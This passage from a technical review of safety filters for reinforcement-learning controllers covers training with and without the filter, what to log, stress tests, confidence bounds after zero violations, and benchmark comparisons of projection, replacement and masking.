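| The filter never changes a safe action | It uses a convex inner approximation, for example only the left side of an obstacle | The best safe policy may be out of reach |
| The filter is a fixed function of state and proposal | It remembers its last choice of side, or it is still training | The same proposal can have different results in the same state |
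| The algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy | Aliasing removes the gradient | Training stops at a poor policy |

If a layer stores its last choice, adding that choice to the state the policy observes makes the fourth assumption hold. An empty safe set is a more serious problem. The layer may then relax the constraints or take a least-harm action, but the theorem covers neither, because both apply only in states from which no policy can guarantee safety. *FAITH* cites the theorem as the ideal case but does not claim that it holds for its learned filter.

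The last assumption reconciles the theorem with the results of Markgraf and colleagues. On the pendulum, A2C with the layer had an average return of −177 without a remedy and −7 with the correction loss, so much better policies were available with the same layer, but plain training did not reach them.

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two simulated driving tasks, with five training runs each. One filter used a learned safety critic. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback, and accepted the proposal only if the car could stop safely. The simulating filter prevented every violation during training. The critic-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with an unfiltered or a constrained learner. Final returns with both filters were at least as high as without them.

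On one task, however, the simulating filter led to a clearly higher return than the critic-based one. Two perfect filters would allow the same optimum, so at least one filter was imperfect or its policy had not finished learning. The true optimum is also unknown, so the tests support the method in practice but do not confirm that it reaches that optimum.

### Adding or removing the layer after training

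The theorem applies to policies that train with the filter. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad show that adding a layer after training can lose reward in Q-learning, which picks the action with the best estimated value, even if the estimates are correct for every safe action. This is again because the nearest safe action need not be the best one. If the training data contain only safe actions, the estimates for unsafe actions are also unreliable, and an unsafe action may be wrongly rated best. They recommend searching only over safe actions, which avoids both problems if the algorithm also does so when it computes its learning targets. In the driving task used to test *FAITH*, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the task policy trained without the filter.

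Removing the layer is riskier. With the layer, proposing (0.9, 0.8) is as good for the robot as proposing (0.2, 0.3), so training does not favor the safe proposal. Without the layer, the first proposal sends the robot towards the wall at 0.9. In Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, TD3 policies from the plain environment arrangement needed about 194 corrections per test episode. The largest reward penalty reduced this to 46, still far too many for the quadrotor to fly without the layer.

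On the energy task, a weight of 1 eliminated corrections in testing, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. With ten test episodes for each of the seven policies, corrections could still occur in about 4% of episodes.

Li and colleagues' shared-load policies also still depended on the layer. Their main reported results are a 49% reduction in unsafe proposals and an 85% reduction in the size of corrections. Under deployment conditions, without the softened correction, the share of unsafe proposals fell only from 29% to 21%, and the average correction from 0.21 to 0.13. They keep the exact QP at deployment.

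Training can also target the policy's proposed actions directly. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates steps that improve task performance with blocks of steps that fit the policy to projected actions. This can reduce the need for corrections, but it does not guarantee that the policy will satisfy the constraints in new states. If the safe set is disconnected and the part containing the better action changes from state to state, a continuous policy may also have to pass through the unsafe actions between parts, for the same reason that no continuous correction can leave all safe actions unchanged.

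*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections by that particular filter. If a builder changes the solver, margins, slack weights or fallback after training, the policy and the changed layer need to be tested together again, because the policy did not train with that layer.

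## Testing a safety layer and reading the results

A policy with a safety layer can pass a test because the layer works, or because the policy never proposed anything unsafe. To tell these apart, the layer should record at every step:

- the outcome: untouched, corrected, relaxed, fallback or timeout;
- which constraints were binding, and how many;
- the size of the correction and of each slack variable;
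- the violation the model predicted for the executed action, and the violation that then occurred;
- the state, both actions and the solve time, so that engineers can replay the step.

A timeout usually triggers the fallback too, so the log should count such a step once, as a timeout.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* summarizes such a log with four numbers: the share of steps with a negative barrier value, the lowest barrier value in each episode, the share of steps with a correction larger than a threshold, and the share of steps with positive slack. The threshold should exceed the solver's tolerance, or rounding errors will count as corrections. The paper uses the slack share to measure how often the constraints conflict. This works with an exact penalty, but a squared penalty leaves some slack whenever a constraint binds, so the slack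 share would include many steps where a safe action existed.

A safety filter can correct actions often and still work well. The filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) intervened more often than a comparison filter but failed to find a solution less often. In one environment, it found none on 0.75% of training steps, compared with 7.15% for the other filter. The paper adds that the corrections can be small enough to preserve the policy's intended behavior.

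### How an average hides the dangerous steps

The following log is invented. It covers 10,000 steps.

| Outcome | Steps | Steps with a true violation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8,200 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Corrected | 1,600 | 16 | 1% |
| Relaxed | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| Fallback | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Timeout | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The overall violation rate was 1%, but it was 38% on the 200 steps where the layer found no safe action (76 violations) and 0.24% on the other 9,800 steps (24 violations). In those 24 cases, the layer had either left the action unchanged or corrected it, and the model predicted that the resulting action was safe, so a better solver would not have helped. Preventing the other 76 would take better constraints, a better fallback or earlier braking.

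The overall violation rate can improve while the layer gets worse. Suppose a new version is tested on an easier course, where it fails to find a safe action on only 50 steps, and 25 of those steps end in a violation. If the rate on the remaining steps is still 0.24%, the overall rate falls to about 0.5%, although half of the steps with no safe action now end in a violation, up from 38%. Comparing versions on the same recorded states avoids this. It also avoids the problem Chen and colleagues encountered, where the least safe layer had the highest feasibility rate because it swung through obstacles into empty space.

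*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, found a similar mixture in real data. It divides the number of violations by the number of times a safety rule applied. For every policy it tested, this rate was about 1.7 to 7 times as high when the robot failed its task as when it succeeded. Successful episodes still had 0.7 to 4.1 violations per hundred times a rule applied, so task success is a poor substitute for measuring safety.

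A violation may also occur later than the step that caused it. For example, if the braking robot's layer constrains only the next position, the log shows "untouched" until the robot reaches the limit, five steps after its last chance to stop in time. Engineers should trace each violation back to the last step at which full braking, or another backup, could still have prevented it.

### Tests that provoke each failure

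The easiest tests to run have known answers and need no simulator. Given the proposal (0.9, 0.8) with C1 and C2, the layer should return (0.2, 0.3), and it should return the same action when C1 is written in decimetres per second. With C1 and C3, it should report a conflict of 0.4. For the steering vehicle, proposals of 0.09 and 0.11 should give −0.3 and 0.5 respectively. Random proposals are also useful, since a well-trained policy may seldom propose actions that make several constraints bind at once.

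The remaining tests run the whole system:

- **Unsafe starting states.** Start the machine too fast or too close to a limit to stop in time. A large starting offset is how Cesareo and colleagues found tilt violations even though their program always had a solution.
- **Disturbances.** Push the machine, or add noise to the action after the correction. Some disturbances should exceed the bound that the model assumes.
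- **Clutter.** Add obstacles, then make them move, then restrict the machine's own movement. In Chen and colleagues' humanoid tests, each of these changes made conflicts more frequent.
- **Narrow gaps.** Shrink a gap in small steps until it closes. A sampling layer will probably start to miss the gap while the machine still fits through it.
- **Deliberate conflicts.** Impose two limits that cannot both hold, and check that the violation falls where the designers decided it should.
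- **A slowed solver.** Delay the solver, then stop it altogether, and check that the machine still receives a command in time. The uncertainty-aware filter ran at up to 25 steps per second on a pendulum, so a machine that needs a command every 20 milliseconds would run on its fallback permanently.

Particular patterns in the log point to particular faults:

| Pattern | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
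|---|---|---|
| The executed action flips between two distant values while the proposal barely changes | A jump between pieces of the safe set | Replay the steps with a rule that favours the last side |
| Steps alternate between untouched and corrected near one limit | The policy keeps pushing against the boundary | Compare the proposals just before each correction |
| Correcting for one constraint breaks another | The one-constraint formula, or a single pass, at a corner | Solve the same step with a full QP solver |
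| Binding constraints are nearly always exceeded slightly | A squared penalty, damping or solver tolerance | Tighten the limits by the usual excess |
| A violation follows a step with no predicted violation | Model error, or a time step that is too long | Compare the predicted and measured next states |
| The machine stands still although every step has a solution | Deadlock at an obstacle | Push it sideways and see whether it returns |
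| Multipliers or slack grow for several steps, then no safe action remains | The constraints react too late | Repeat the run with earlier braking |
| The search finds nothing | Possibly a missed safe action | Run an exact solver or a much larger search on the saved state |

These are first guesses, and one pattern can have several causes. Sensor noise, for example, can also make an action flip, and the saved state can help tell the causes apart.

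### What zero violations can show

Suppose each test episode has the same, independent chance p of a violation. Then n episodes all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of n independent episodes has a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is about 1.5% after 200 such episodes and 0.15% after 2,000. Showing that fewer than one episode in 10,000 has a violation takes about 30,000 episodes without one.

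*CORE-RL* (2026) uses an exact method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers tests with some failures. Showing with 90% confidence that a policy fails in at most 5% of episodes takes about 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. Engineers should fix the number of episodes in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the bound on the failure rate too low.

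The bound is based on the number of episodes rather than steps because consecutive steps share nearly the same state, so 2,000 clean steps in one run are much weaker evidence than 2,000 clean runs. The Koopman paper reports a violation rate of 0.000 with its filter on a pole-balancing task and 0.230 without it, which is good evidence that the filter helps. But each of the three training runs had only ten evaluation episodes at the end, and 30 clean episodes leave an upper bound of about 10% on the chance of a violation per episode.

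The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Medicine has the same problem with side effects that never appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/n rule can be applied to subgroups. If only 20 of the 200 clean episodes contained a narrow gap, the bound for narrow gaps is about 14%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for them. A monitor that checks positions only at the controller's time steps can miss a collision between steps. If it catches half of all violations, the bound for 200 clean episodes doubles to 3%.

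### What a formal guarantee adds

A proof can cover every state and disturbance in its model, including those never tested. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a proof requires the system to start in a verified state, the sensors to be accurate within known bounds, and the model to include everything the real system can do that affects safety. Engineers can check the model against recordings of the real system, but the recordings may omit behaviour that affects safety.

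A test needs no model, but it covers only the conditions tested. Tests and proofs therefore fail in different ways, and a builder can use one to check the other. If a layer with a proof violates a constraint even once in testing, either an assumption or the code is wrong. The builder can detect a bad assumption before any violation occurs by counting the logged steps on which the measured next state fell outside the predicted set.

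### Projection, replacement and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues also compared projection with two other ways to use a verified set of safe actions. *Replacement* discards an unsafe proposal and executes either a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller. *Masking* prevents the policy from proposing unsafe actions. Their version for continuous actions shrinks the policy's whole output range to fit a box of safe actions.

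The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and is subject to random disturbances. All the methods used the same precomputed set of safe states. The researchers trained five algorithms, two of which chose from a list of discrete actions, with ten training runs for each configuration. The table gives post-training quadrotor results for two of the continuous-action algorithms, TD3 and PPO. Rewards closer to zero are better.

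| Method | TD3 reward | TD3 steps changed | PPO reward | PPO steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | −0.90 | – | −0.86 | – |
| Projection | −0.25 | 26% | −0.31 | 47% |
| Random safe action | −0.19 | 12% | −0.39 | 23% |
| Fail-safe controller | −0.26 | 5% | −0.27 | 27% |
| Masking | −0.16 | – | −0.43 | – |

The paper measures masking by how much it shrinks the set of actions, which isn't comparable with the share of steps changed. Without a safety layer, the TD3 and PPO policies had violation rates of 95% and 94%. With any of the methods, there were no violations during or after training. The results after training come from 30 episodes, which alone would put an upper bound of about 10% on the violation rate, so most of the evidence for safety comes from the proof and the much longer training runs.

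Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement with a random safe action earned more reward than projection or masking. The ranking depended on the algorithm, as the table shows, and masking did best with TD3 and worst with PPO. Projection relied more heavily on the layer, and this difference was more consistent across algorithms. With SAC, a third algorithm for continuous actions, projection changed the action in 52% of steps, compared with 5% for random replacement. Subtracting a penalty from the reward after each unsafe proposal generally helped. For PPO with random replacement, the penalty raised the reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut the share of changed steps from 23% to 10%.

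Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a barrier function or predictive controller is already available. Projection puts the action on the boundary of the safe set, which often leaves a smaller safe set at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can shrink the set to almost nothing. Small numerical errors then make the projection's optimization problem infeasible even though a safe action exists in theory. They had to reuse earlier solutions or call the fail-safe controller when this happened. They suggest aiming slightly inside the set rather than at its boundary.

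This advice may not carry over to other machines. Both tasks reward staying near a resting point, where an arbitrary safe action does little harm, but such an action could ruin a humanoid's step. The quadrotor's safe actions also formed a convex set that was never truly empty, so the comparison did not test disconnected sets or constraints that cannot all be met.

In one baseline, PPO with discrete actions and no safety layer had no violations in its quadrotor episodes after training, and its reward of −0.11 matched the best result with a layer. Someone who had tested only the version with a layer might have credited the layer for the lack of violations. Testers should therefore always run the same episodes without the layer too.

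### The early SafeRL-Kit benchmarks

The linear layer of Dalal and colleagues did poorly in benchmarks from 2022. In the first SafeRL-Kit study, Zhang and colleagues compared it with a method that hands control to a recovery policy and with three methods that build the constraint into the policy's training. On the speed-limit task, the layer left 76 unsafe steps per episode, the recovery policy left 187, and the other three left between 5 and 8. In traffic, the recovery policy left 14, about as many as the layer, and the other three left between 3 and 9. The paper's text gives violation rates of around 10% for both the layer and the recovery policy on the speed-limit task, but the counts in its table are 15% and 37% of a full 500-step episode.

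The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to six tasks with five training runs each. On a navigation task among hazards, 5.2% of steps after training were unsafe with the linear layer and 5.4% with no constraint. During training, the layer's effect varied widely between tasks. It cut the share of unsafe steps from 63% to 8% on the speed-limit task and from 12.8% to 5.8% on the navigation task, but only from 42% to 39% on the quadrotor task. It made almost no difference on the robot-arm task. Some of the unsafe training steps may have occurred during a warm-up period. In the first study, the layer was inactive for the first fifth of training while its model learned.

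Both studies report only the reward and the number of unsafe steps, in testing and in training. That is not enough to tell apart the two causes of violations that Zhang and colleagues propose, error in the linear model and looking only one step ahead. Comparing a log of predicted violations with the true ones could distinguish them. Model error would show up as violations after steps predicted to be safe, whereas if the short horizon is the cause, the predictions stay accurate until no safe action is left.
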